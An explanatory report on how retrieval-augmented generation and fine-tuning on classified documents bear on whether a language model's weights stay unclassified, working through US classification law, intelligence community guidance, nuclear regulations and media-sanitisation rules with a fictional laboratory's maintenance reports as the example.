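# How retrieval and fine-tuning on classified documents affect whether model weights stay unclassified

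## How retrieval and fine-tuning work, and what makes information classified

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. Companies train these models mostly on public and licensed text, then supply them to customers, including governments. The base model is the model as supplied, before any contact with the customer's own documents.

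When a government laboratory buys a base model, the model hasn't been trained on the laboratory's most useful documents, because they are secret. The laboratory can leave the weights alone and have software look up relevant documents whenever someone asks a question, which is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Or it can continue training the model on the documents, which is called fine-tuning and changes the weights. Either method lets the model answer from the documents, but the choice may affect whether the weights stay unclassified. The laboratory can return unclassified weights to the developer or give them to staff without clearance, but it has to keep classified weights under guard.

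US practice was long limited to retrieval, so models in classified settings could read classified data but could not be trained on it. In March 2026 The Decoder, relaying a story in MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on such data.

Suppose a fictional laboratory holds 10,000 maintenance reports of 1,000 words each, about the pumps, valves and cranes of an imaginary plant. Nothing in them resembles real weapons information, but the laboratory has classified them all as Secret. These reports form the document store, which contains ten million words, or 60 megabytes of plain text at about six bytes a word. The laboratory's base model, also fictional, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, so its file is 140 gigabytes.

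### One question through retrieval

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the reports and cuts them into passages, say five 200-word passages per report, or 50,000 in all. A separate and much smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. At 1,024 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, the index takes up about 205 megabytes, more than three times the size of the text.

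Suppose an engineer asks which pumps lost pressure after a gasket change. A well-built system first checks who is asking and which reports that person may see. If the engineer may see the 3,000 reports from one building, the system searches only the 15,000 passages from those reports and skips the other 35,000. The check has to come before the search because any passage that reaches the model's input can appear in the answer, even if the model is instructed to withhold it.

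The embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers as well. The search compares that list, *q*, with the list *d* of each permitted passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Because the comparison works on meaning, the search can find a passage about a worn seal even though the engineer wrote "gasket". The system copies the text of the best matches, here five, into the model's input along with standing instructions and the question. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Every step of the calculation uses the weights without changing them.

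The calculation does create new data in the machine's memory. The model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole input again for each new token. If the imaginary model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, the five passages, about 1,300 tokens, produce 213 million numbers, or about 426 megabytes. That is about 70,000 times the size of the original six kilobytes of secret text.

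What remains after a response depends on how the laboratory has set up the system. Just Security's *The Law Already Supports AI in Government*, which urges federal agencies to adopt retrieval, describes a session in which the model uses the documents for one response and then discards them, with "no memory, no storage, no learning". That is true of the weights, but other parts of the system may keep data. The same article advises agencies to switch off unnecessary logging and acknowledges that someone might partly reconstruct text from embeddings. A chat history keeps the question and the answer, a log may keep the passages too, and some software keeps key-value caches for reuse. The index stays in place throughout. Bodea and colleagues distinguish five kinds of leakage in such systems, four from data moving through the system and one from what users type.

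Withdrawing a report is simpler with retrieval than with fine-tuning. The laboratory deletes the report from the store and its five embeddings from the index, and later searches can't return it.

### One report through fine-tuning

One of the reports contains the sentence "Pump 14 lost pressure after the gasket hardened." The training software gives the model the words through "gasket" and checks the probability that the model assigns to the actual next word, "hardened." The loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the base model gives "hardened" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero.

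From the loss the software calculates a gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, perhaps 0.00001, that keeps the steps short. Most training software refines this rule by also taking earlier gradients into account. After enough steps, the model may give "hardened" a probability of 0.6 in that place, for a loss of about 0.5. Training on the sentence makes tiny changes to a great many numbers in the file, but the software never writes the sentence itself there.

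The software processes the reports in batches and averages the gradients over each batch. With 100 reports to a batch, one pass through the store takes 100 updates, and three passes take 300. Each update mixes the influence of 100 reports and starts from weights that all the earlier updates have changed. Afterwards, nobody can identify which weights hold report number 4,217, and deleting that report from the store does not change the weights. Just Security's main objection to fine-tuning on sensitive data is that the data becomes hard to audit, delete or control once it is in the weights. The sure way to remove a report is to retrain the base model without it.

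The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a file of all the current weights, usually with running averages of past gradients so that training can resume after an interruption. A single training run can leave several large files, all shaped by the secret reports. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the reports' wording someone could extract from them.

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources because it leaves the base weights frozen and adjusts only a small file of extra weights, which the model uses alongside them. The usual kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a table of base weights *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin tables, *B* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product *BA* has the same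 shape as *W*, so the model can use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 262,144 numbers, one for every 256 in *W*. An adapter that covers two such tables in each layer of an 80-layer model has about 42 million weights and fits in 84 megabytes.

Keeping the files separate appeals to a laboratory worried about secrecy because the 84-megabyte file holds everything the training took from the reports. The 140-gigabyte base file stays identical to the one the developer supplied, which anyone can confirm by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. But common tools can permanently add *BA* to *W* to make the model run a little faster, and the merged file then carries the influence of the reports just as a fully fine-tuned one does. The US intelligence community calls adapting a model by changing its weights "modification" and extending it without changing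 them "augmentation".

### Two systems of secrecy

Two bodies of US law determine whether any of these files is classified. Most classified information is national security information, which presidents regulate by executive order. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still defined the rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

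Information can be classified under the order only if it meets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must decide to do so. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level depends on how severe that damage would be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, it stays unclassified. The official also sets a declassification date, normally no more than 25 years away, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources.

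The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear weapons information, and the executive order expressly states that the act takes precedence. The act defines Restricted Data as data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate energy, except for data the government has since declassified or removed from the category. In 1995 the National Academies' *A Description of the Current System* explained that the Department of Energy treats such information as "born classified", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, without any official's decision and even if the government had no part in producing it.

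Under the department's current regulation, in *Title 10* of the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes a determination. The director has some discretion. Under the eCFR's rules for these determinations, basic science is presumed unclassified and detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed classified. The director may not classify new information if the need to do so is in significant doubt, but information that is Restricted Data has no expiry date for that status.

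The two systems would treat the output of a model that had never been given classified documents differently. If the model used public physics to produce a passage that fit the definition of Restricted Data, the passage would immediately be presumed classified, whoever was running the model. An equally sensitive passage about radar would become national security information only if the government had some control over it and an official then classified it.

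Classification also carries over from one document to another. An analyst who summarises a Secret report in a memo has to copy the report's markings to the memo, which is called derivative classification. The Obama administration's order defines this as including, rewording or "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and marking the new material to match its source. People who do this don't need the authority to classify information originally. The rules are tighter for Restricted Data. Subpart D of the regulation, also in the eCFR's *Title 10*, reserves the task for specially trained classifiers, who must work within their own field and from an approved guide or bulletin or from a source document with markings on each portion. The order's definition clearly covers an answer that paraphrases five Secret passages, but it is harder to apply to weights that training has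 adjusted towards predicting those passages, because it dates from a time when new material meant something a classifier could read.

Items that are unclassified individually can become classified when compiled. Under the executive order, this happens if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not. Under the nuclear rules, it happens if the selection, arrangement or completeness of many similar items adds enough value. For example, ten thousand maintenance reports on events such as a pump failure may together show how many weeks a year the plant stands idle. An index built from such reports, or an adapter trained on them, could therefore be classified even if every report is unclassified.

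To see classified information under the executive order, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which is a determination that the person requires that specific information for an authorised government task. The nuclear laboratories use clearances called Q and L. According to a table in the Department of Energy's order *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), a Q clearance is sufficient for Restricted Data on nuclear weapons up to Top Secret, while an L clearance is sufficient only up to Confidential. Certain sensitive categories, called Sigmas, require further authorisation. That Department of Energy order also allows nuclear weapon data only on networks whose controls limit access to people with a need to know for "the specific information being accessed".

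Retrieval can apply such a rule to each report because the system checks permissions before it searches. With fine-tuned weights, the engineer with permission for 3,000 reports would be querying a model trained on all 10,000, and no setting could guarantee that its answers drew only on those 3,000. The laboratory would have to restrict the model to people with permission for every report or train a separate adapter for each group of readers.

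### Three questions about one model

The question of whether a laboratory's AI is classified may refer to the content of the weights, the handling of a particular copy, or the system as a whole, and the answers can differ.

The regulation in the eCFR distinguishes information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the medium that holds it. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information". A file of weights is matter in this sense, and the definition has no exemption for numbers that no human can read. Retrieval does not change the weights, so it adds no classified information to the file. The file could still contain some from earlier training. Under the eCFR's rules a leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, so public text can contain information that is still classified, and a base model trained on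 a large part of the internet may have learned some before the laboratory bought it. Whether a fine-tuned file is classified depends on what the training left in it, and because the definition includes the word "reveals", what a determined person can extract is also relevant.

Handling is a separate matter, because two identical files can need different treatment. Suppose one copy of the base model is on the developer's public website and another has spent a year on a computer that processes Secret reports. The second copy contains nothing that the first lacks, but someone has to establish this before it leaves the building. The eCFR requires anything that potentially contains Restricted Data to be protected at the highest level it might merit until a qualified person has reviewed it. If no guidance covers the case, it must be protected as at least Secret while the Office of Classification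 decides. A file can therefore be restricted because of doubt alone. A reviewer can resolve the doubt about a memo by reading it, and about an untouched base model by comparing its checksum with the developer's, but neither method works on weights that fine-tuning has changed.

The system as a whole includes the document store, the index, the caches, the logs and the machines that hold them. The Obama administration's order calls for uniform procedures to keep unauthorised people out of every computer system that processes or stores classified information. A retrieval system with unclassified weights still holds 10,000 Secret reports in plain text, and its answers repeat parts of them, so retrieval has no advantage over fine-tuning for the system as a whole. At best, the weights are an unclassified component that the laboratory could take out of the classified system and use elsewhere.

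## What the official rules say about modified and augmented models

The executive order on classification and the Department of Energy's nuclear regulation determine whether a model's weights are classified, but neither mentions weights. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on classified reports therefore has to reason from general definitions that officials wrote with documents in mind. The US intelligence community has published guidance that covers both retrieval and fine-tuning, but its lawyers wrote it to protect Americans' privacy, and it doesn't determine whether weights are classified.

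### The intelligence community's guidance

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the eighteen US intelligence agencies, released interim guidance on foundation models, AI models trained on broad data for many uses. The terms "modification" and "augmentation" come from this guidance, which gives further training on an agency's collected data as an example of modification and connecting a model to more data or tools as an example of augmentation (Intelligence Community, 2024). Fine-tuning is therefore modification, and retrieval is augmentation.

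The guidance concerns Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order on how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information. Under that order, agencies may handle information about US persons (broadly, American citizens, permanent residents and US organisations) only under guidelines that the Attorney General has approved. The guidance explains how those guidelines apply to AI models that use "covered information", meaning the information that an agency's own guidelines protect. An agency could follow the guidance fully and still not know whether its model was classified, because covered information is a different category from classified information. For example, an unclassified list of Americans' phone numbers can be covered, while a Secret report on a foreign radar may not be.

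Buying a model does not generally count as "collecting" the data its developer used for training. Whether it does in a particular case depends largely on whether the agency could access the training data in its original form, perhaps by reverse engineering the model, and whether it had the authority and intent to do so.

An agency's guidelines apply when it uses covered information it has collected to modify a model or to augment one, for example through retrieval. These guidelines include any rules on using, querying, keeping and sharing the information. For either method, the agency needs an authorised purpose, and if the information came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI beforehand.

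The methods differ most clearly in how the rules treat prompts. An analyst who searches a database of intercepted messages for an American's name normally has to follow query rules. Under the guidance, query rules that apply to the data an agency used to train or modify a model may also apply to the prompts people give it. The drafters give the example of a model fine-tuned on data collected under Executive Order 12333, and state that the order's query rules would apply. On a strict reading, asking such a model to shorten a memo would count as a query of every message in its training set.

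The guidance has no matching sentence for augmentation. With retrieval, the software's search of the document store is a query of collected data, so the rules would presumably apply to it. An analyst could switch the search off for a prompt that didn't need it. An agency could likewise unload an adapter, but it couldn't switch off the fine-tuning in a fully fine-tuned model.

The guidance does not authorise an agency to share a model with another agency or anyone else after modifying or augmenting it with collected information. Any proposal to do so needs separate consideration under the applicable law and policy. Read literally, this wording has an odd result for retrieval. If an agency connects a commercial model to a store of intercepted messages for a year and then disconnects it, the guidance gives no permission to share the model, because the agency has augmented it, even though the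 weights are still identical to the developer's. A lawyer could reasonably answer that the agency would be sharing only the commercial product.

It is unclear whether the Interim Guidance is still in force. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That phrase may cover the Interim Guidance, whose six-monthly reviews are timed from the 2024 memorandum. However, the Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page lists the guidance, and so does a renamed version of the page, *SI Ethics*, which gives the guidance's title with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The renaming probably came after the June memorandum, which still used "artificial intelligence". This is weak evidence that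 the guidance survives, because the list also includes the governance framework that accompanied the rescinded memorandum, and someone may simply have replaced one term with the other throughout.

In the new memorandum, the White House also directs agencies to make their customised AI available across the national security agencies where possible. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of defence, energy and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to begin joint exchanges of AI data and models. They must do so within their existing authorities, so a model that one agency had fine-tuned on intercepted messages would still need clearing under the Attorney General's guidelines before another agency could use it. The memorandum's public text has no rule on how to classify such a model, though it provides for a classified annex.

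### Feldman's argument that database rules do not fit weights

Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that the guidance imposes rules on fine-tuned models that make sense only for databases. The Attorney General's guidelines date from a time when agencies collected, stored, searched, shared and eventually deleted records. Feldman says training turns documents into statistical patterns across the weights, leaving no copy to search for or delete. Feldman also wrote the 2025 Just Security article that urged agencies to adopt retrieval.

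Feldman tests this against the Defense Department's version of the guidelines, which lets an agency keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. If one document in a fine-tuning set reached that limit, the agency might have to discard the whole model, because only retraining reliably removes a document's influence. The sharing rules require recipients to need the information, so every user of the model might need permission to see the entire training set, even if the model never repeated any of it. For bulk transfers, senior officials must certify that no smaller amount would do, but an agency can't share part of a model. The query rules call for narrow searches with written justifications, but a prompt makes the model generate text rather than look up a record.

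The guidance applies the rules on querying and retention "where applicable", which might let an agency decide that some of them don't apply to weights. Feldman rejects this reading. The main instruction is that agencies "must comply", and a cautious general counsel would interpret that duty broadly and the exception narrowly.

Feldman expects agencies to respond by avoiding fine-tuning. They can buy a commercial model, but they usually can't inspect its training data and may come to depend on the vendor. Or they can use retrieval, which keeps the sensitive data in a database, where the old rules fit. Feldman considers retrieval legally safer but no substitute for fine-tuning, because it adds delay, requires a well-maintained database and may perform worse on specialised work. Feldman therefore proposes a safe harbour for models whose builders can show that the model doesn't memorise covered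 information, have tested it against attack, and filter personal information from its answers. In the longer term, Feldman wants the guidelines to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it.

Feldman's example of a fine-tuned model is Scale AI's Defense Llama, which already runs on classified government networks. It is a version of Meta's Llama further trained on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence community guides. Those texts probably contain little information about private Americans, so the guidance seems to discourage fine-tuning on collected intelligence more than fine-tuning in general, a narrower effect than Feldman predicts.

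Feldman concedes that models sometimes repeat passages from training, especially passages that appeared often or had unusual wording. The case for treating fine-tuned weights like their training data starts from this fact. If a model can still recite an intercepted message after the five-year limit, then for the person it concerns, the agency still holds that message. Retraining is then a consequence of having used data with an expiry date, and the rule is working as it should. If nobody can extract the message, Feldman's objection is much stronger, because discarding the model would protect no one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how convincingly an agency can show what its model has retained, as the safe harbour would require it to do.

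The guidance's treatment of commercial models gives some further support to the stricter view. An agency that buys a model usually can't access the original training data, while an agency that fine-tunes a model on its own files already has the fine-tuning data. Feldman accepts that this difference is a defensible reason to give the second agency more duties. It explains the duties attached to the files, but it doesn't establish that the same duties should apply to the weights.

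Feldman's remedy is harder to apply to classified information. It would judge compliance by "what the user sees", which could work while an agency controls the model and can filter and log its answers. But someone who steals the weights, or receives them because the agency considers them unclassified, can run them without those controls. Safeguards applied during training, such as differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one document, would stay with the weights. Filters for personal information also look for recognisable items such as names and identification numbers, but a model could express a secret fact about a pump in almost any words. When deciding whether to classify weights, an agency has to consider what a determined person could learn from them.

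### How the nuclear regulation treats a file

Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), 10 CFR part 1045, a file of weights is classified matter if it contains or reveals classified information. The regulation also sets out who decides whether a file does so, and on what basis.

A trained Restricted Data classifier, who may work for a contractor, usually makes the first decision. If no guide, bulletin or marked source document applies, the question goes through the agency's Restricted Data management official to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the director must report an initial determination within 90 days of receiving the file.

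A classifier can raise a file's classification more easily than lower it. A classifier can use a marked source document to classify something new, but never to lower its level. Lowering the level requires an appropriate guide or bulletin, and declassifying a file requires separate authority from the department. Anyone whose negligence leads to misclassification faces sanctions, though the regulation also forbids classifying information merely to delay the release of something that doesn't need protection. A classifier reviewing a model fine-tuned on Secret documents would therefore have a straightforward basis for marking it Secret and much less basis for calling it unclassified.

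Besides compilation, the regulation has a rule for association, in which a few different facts become classified when combined, such as an unclassified part number and an unclassified list of the machines that use the part. A classifier can decide a case of association, but can act on a compilation only if a guide has a topic for it. If no guide does, the director may decide for Restricted Data. Compilation can also raise the level of items already classified, so ten thousand Secret reports could in principle make a Top Secret collection. Nobody may portion mark matter classified by compilation, so the markings can't show which parts are safe to separate.

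The director or another authorised Energy Department official has to review any file that potentially contains Restricted Data before it is released to the public. A Restricted Data classifier can review files for other purposes. Files awaiting review count as working papers, and a classifier has to review them before they leave the group that produced them, before anyone files them permanently, or once 180 days have passed since their last change. On that wording, a fine-tuning checkpoint that an engineer kept unchanged for seven months would need its own formal decision. A retrieval index that the laboratory updates every week might never reach the 180-day limit, but the other two conditions would still apply.

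Restricted Data does not become unclassified automatically with age, and the same is true of files that mix it with ordinary national security information. An authorised official has to act before such a file can become unclassified.

The Department of Energy nearly put an expiry date on the regulation in 2026. Its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended part 1045 after five years unless the department extended it. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew that rule on 9 July after adverse comments, four days before it was due to take effect. The department could still add the expiry date through the slower process, because its companion proposal has identical provisions.

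### Four files under the nuclear rules

Suppose the 10,000 fictional maintenance reports are marked Secret Restricted Data, and the laboratory has to decide the classification status of an unchanged base model, an adapter, a fully fine-tuned model and a retrieval index.

Reading Secret reports through retrieval adds nothing classified to the base model's unchanged weights. This is an inference from the regulation's definitions, because its text does not discuss retrieval. The weights file may still contain leaked Restricted Data from the developer's training. A separate Department of Energy rule could apply if a company's model works out something new from public physics. The department can classify information as Restricted Data even if a private party generated it outside a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that decision, which must be in writing, and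 the department must announce it in the Federal Register. This procedure qualifies the idea that nuclear information is classified from the moment it is created.

The regulation bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that something in the open literature is classified or technically accurate. Publicly downloadable weights are arguably open literature, though the regulation doesn't address the point. If laboratory staff found that a downloadable base model could already output a classified design detail, they might be unable to tell the developer why they were worried about it.

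The adapter is a new file that the laboratory made from Secret reports. The regulation's definition of a source document and the executive order's definition of derivative classification both cover information generated "in new form". If the base model with the adapter can reproduce a classified sentence from a report, the adapter almost certainly reveals classified information. The adapter can't produce text by itself, but that gives little protection when anyone can obtain the base model. If testers recover nothing, the adapter's status is less certain, because a failed extraction doesn't prove that the information is absent and the regulation has no test for how hard someone must try.

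A classifier who found no guidance on such an adapter would have to refer it to a higher authority, and the laboratory would have to protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data in the meantime. The classifier could also use the reports as source documents and mark the adapter to match. The director could also decide that an adapter trained on all 10,000 reports should be classified at a higher level than any single report, because it might combine facts from across the collection.

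A laboratory still has a good reason not to merge the adapter into the base model. The regulation recommends putting Restricted Data in a classified addendum when this would make more information public or simplify handling. An adapter resembles such an addendum because the laboratory can lock up the 84-megabyte file without changing the status of the 140-gigabyte base model. This is an analogy, since the rule was drafted for documents.

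A fully fine-tuned model has no separate addendum, so if training has left recoverable Restricted Data anywhere in the weights, the whole file is classified matter. For a document that isn't going to the public, a classifier at the originating agency can sometimes remove the portions marked as Restricted Data and have the rest reviewed. The laboratory would have no practical way to redact the model like this, because the process requires portion markings and nobody can mark the weights that correspond to a given report.

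Because Restricted Data has no expiry date, a small amount of it could keep much other material classified. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 reports contained Restricted Data, while the other 9,990 fell under the executive order and would become unclassified after 25 years. If the laboratory kept the reports in a document store, it could release the 9,990 on schedule, after any necessary review, and keep the ten classified. If it had fine-tuned a model on all 10,000, the model file would remain classified until an authorised official acted, as long as it still contained or revealed anything from the ten. Under the regulation, a mixed file without portion markings carries no declassification instructions.

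The retrieval index is easier to classify than either set of trained weights. Most such systems store the passages' text alongside the embeddings, and text copied from Secret reports is plainly classified. An index of embeddings without the text would be harder to classify. Embeddings are representations of data and therefore matter, but how much they reveal depends on how well someone could reconstruct the passages from them. Arranging 50,000 passages by meaning might also justify classification by compilation, at a higher level than the reports themselves. The index would then lose some of its advantage over weights because, although software could still delete one report's entries, the laboratory couldn't treat the remaining entries as separately marked portions.

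An answer printed or exported from a classified computer system that is marked as Restricted Data must be either a properly marked working paper or a final product that has been reviewed and marked. Otherwise, someone with the appropriate authority must review it. The regulation does not distinguish between an answer that quotes a passage from the document store and one that a fine-tuned model generates from its weights.

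### What the newer official statements leave open

The 30 March *Notice 2026-01* from ISOO (2026), the office that supervises classification, covers the use of AI with classified national security information outside the nuclear system. It prohibits staff from entering classified information into any AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for classified information. It advises agencies to involve their technology, security and classification staff when deciding what a particular system may receive.

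The notice also describes open, closed and asymmetric AI systems. An open system may update its outputs or its "internal parameters", such as weights, in response to new information. A closed system stays fixed after deployment unless its developers or administrators change it. An asymmetric system takes in outside information, perhaps from a periodically refreshed knowledge base, but doesn't pass the user's information beyond a set boundary.

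ISOO's categories do not correspond to modification and augmentation. A model that a laboratory fine-tuned on 10,000 Secret reports and then froze would qualify as closed, even though its weights might contain classified information. A retrieval system with unchanged weights could be asymmetric, because its document store keeps growing. The categories help an agency work out where a user's input might go, but not how to classify weights after training. For that, the underlying executive order contains only the general rules on derivative classification and compilation.

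In 2025, the National Security Agency and partners including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance on AI data security. HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* reported that it sets out best practices for protecting data throughout the development, testing and operation of AI systems. That includes both fine-tuning sets and retrieval stores. But the guidance is about protecting data, and an agency would still need classification authority to decide whether a trained model's weights are classified.

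Congress considered the subject more directly in the House's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026 (House of Representatives, 2025), which included a section on harmonising policies for using classified data to train or refine AI models. Judging by its title, agencies' policies differed, or legislators thought they might. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists the AI provisions for intelligence agencies in the defence act that became law in December 2025. These include sections on security guidance, on tracking and scaling up AI tools, and on testing public models in classified environments. None has a title matching the House's section on training data, although that section's substance could have moved elsewhere in the act.

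Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was developing a policy framework and standards to speed AI adoption. The June memorandum called for a new policy on AI governance in national security systems by 3 September 2026.

None of the published rules and guidance described here settles how to classify weights that an agency has trained on classified documents. The nuclear regulation comes closest, since its definitions cover the weights file and it names the director who can decide whether the file is classified. The director can also approve an alternative to the regulation's procedures, so an agency could propose a way to review a model that nobody can read line by line. A decision might not become public, because the director's determinations go into classification guides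 where appropriate, and agencies must restrict even unclassified guides to people with a need to know.

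## Whether a model that only reads classified documents can be released

A laboratory that uses only retrieval can argue simply that its base model hasn't become classified. The software reads the weights file but never writes to it, so the file's cryptographic hash, a checksum that is very hard to forge, still matches that of the developer's copy outside. Matching hashes mean the files are identical, and the outside copy has never been exposed to the document store, so the inside copy can't contain anything from the store.

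Microsoft relied on the first part of this argument in May 2024, when it installed a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud isolated from the internet. Manson reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024) that the model was static, meaning it could read files without learning from them. William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, said the government could keep its model "clean" this way. His statement describes how Microsoft configured its software. Someone else could check the result by hashing the weights, but the developer would have to supply the original hash for comparison because GPT-4's weights aren't public.

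### What a matching hash proves

When the fictional laboratory starts its model, the software copies 140 gigabytes of weights from a drive into the processors' memory and works from that copy. Engineers can write-protect the file on the drive, which usually makes it easy to keep the file unchanged. But at many installations, engineers first convert the developer's file to another format, split it between machines or compress it, and the new file has a different hash even though nobody has trained the model. The laboratory can keep the original for comparison, or someone outside can repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results. The second method only works if the conversion produces exactly the same file every time.

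The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the 140 gigabytes changes about half of those 256 bits. Simpler checksums catch accidental damage, but someone hiding a deliberate change can adjust other bytes so that the checksum still matches. No published method could do this to SHA-256 with a realistic amount of computing. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker, and researchers have constructed different files with the same hash for each function.

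This protection matters because text is easy to hide in a file of weights. The 10,000 reports take up 60 megabytes, or 480 million bits. An insider could fit all of them into the base model's file by overwriting the lowest bit of one weight in every 146, and the model would probably answer questions about as well as before. A reviewer who only tested its answers might therefore miss the change, but comparing hashes would reveal it. The reviewer can bring the developer's hash into the classified system and compare it with the file's hash there, so that only the result has to leave the system.

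The weaker point in the argument is its assumption that the outside copy is clean. Suppose the developer trains version 2 of its model on conversations saved from the laboratory. The laboratory's copy of version 2 will match the developer's, and both may contain material from the reports. To rule this out, the laboratory needs a hash recorded before the model first read the reports, because weights that were already complete can't depend on what the model read later. It also needs good reason to believe that the developer never had access to the reports. Even then, a match shows only that the weights' status hasn't changed, since both copies may hold Restricted Data that had already leaked.

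A hash also covers only one file, so the laboratory has to account separately for any adapter, cache or log.

### The file and the drive that holds it

Even a perfect match doesn't allow anyone to carry the drive out of the building. A policy that NSA (2019) issued for its own systems requires staff to protect a drive at the level of the data on it or of the most restrictive data accessible on the system where they used it, whichever is stricter. A drive that moves to a stricter system takes on the stricter level permanently. A drive that holds only a public model therefore becomes a Secret drive when someone plugs it into a Secret system, even if nobody copies any reports to it. The agency reissued this policy in August 2023, so some details may have changed.

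The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for civilian agencies, makes a similar assumption. Its July 2025 draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) advised organisations to assume that storage contains information as sensitive as the system it came from. One reason is that drives keep data in places users can't reach. A drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity might offer its user only 900, and old data can remain in the other 124 after someone overwrites everything visible.

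The draft describes three methods of sanitisation. "Clearing" a drive means overwriting it through its normal interface, which stops simple attempts at recovery. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even with advanced laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive reusable. "Destroying" it makes both recovery and reuse impossible. The final version, which NIST (2025) released that September, leaves most technical details to an industry standard, the National Security Agency's specifications or a standard the organisation has approved.

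These guidelines don't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve them. In practice they overlap with the rules for national security systems. The Defense Department checklist in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025) refers to both NIST's guidelines and the National Security Agency's manual. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, includes NIST's requirements in its cybersecurity programme, along with the department's own and those for national security systems.

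NSA's current *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires staff to disintegrate classified solid-state drives or burn them at more than 500°C, unless the agency's product lists specify another method. Ordinary working memory need not be destroyed, because removing all power, including backup batteries, sanitises it within an hour. The large memories on AI processors work the same way, so switching off the machine should clear the weights and passages in them, although other chips on the same board may keep data. Once a drive has been destroyed, officials can "administratively declassify" its remains. According to the manual, this is unrelated to declassification under the executive order, so destroying a drive does not change the status of the reports or the model.

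Laboratories therefore usually leave the copy on the classified side where it is, or destroy it, and keep using the identical copy outside. Because nothing has to leave the classified side, the question of release rarely comes up in practice for a retrieval system, which is a large part of retrieval's advantage. A fine-tuned model has no identical copy outside, because what training added exists only on the classified side. To share it, a laboratory would have to bring out the file itself, and would first need a ruling on what the weights contain.

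A laboratory might occasionally still need the inside copy, for example if the developer had stopped distributing that version. The 2019 policy allows staff to write less restricted data from a classified system onto a brand-new drive through a special transfer process. A supervisor and a security officer must authorise the transfer in writing, and unclassified data meant for the public also needs a prepublication review. A matching hash would be strong evidence for that review but wouldn't replace the authorisation.

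Moving data into a classified system is easier. The same policy allows an unclassified optical disc to stay unclassified after use in such a system if the user can confirm that the disc drive is read-only. The laboratory could bring in the developer's file on two 100-gigabyte discs and compare it byte by byte with the copy already inside, so the check would not depend on the hash function.

### Indirect routes from the documents to the weights

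Laboratories and developers routinely improve, shrink and replace their models, and several of these processes can carry information from the document store into a new set of weights.

Many chat services save conversations and users' ratings so that the developer can train later versions on them. If 200 people at the laboratory each asked 20 questions a day, the model would give a million answers in 250 working days. Removing the retrieved passages from those records wouldn't make them safe for training, because an answer such as "Pump 14 and Pump 22" may reveal the secret by itself.

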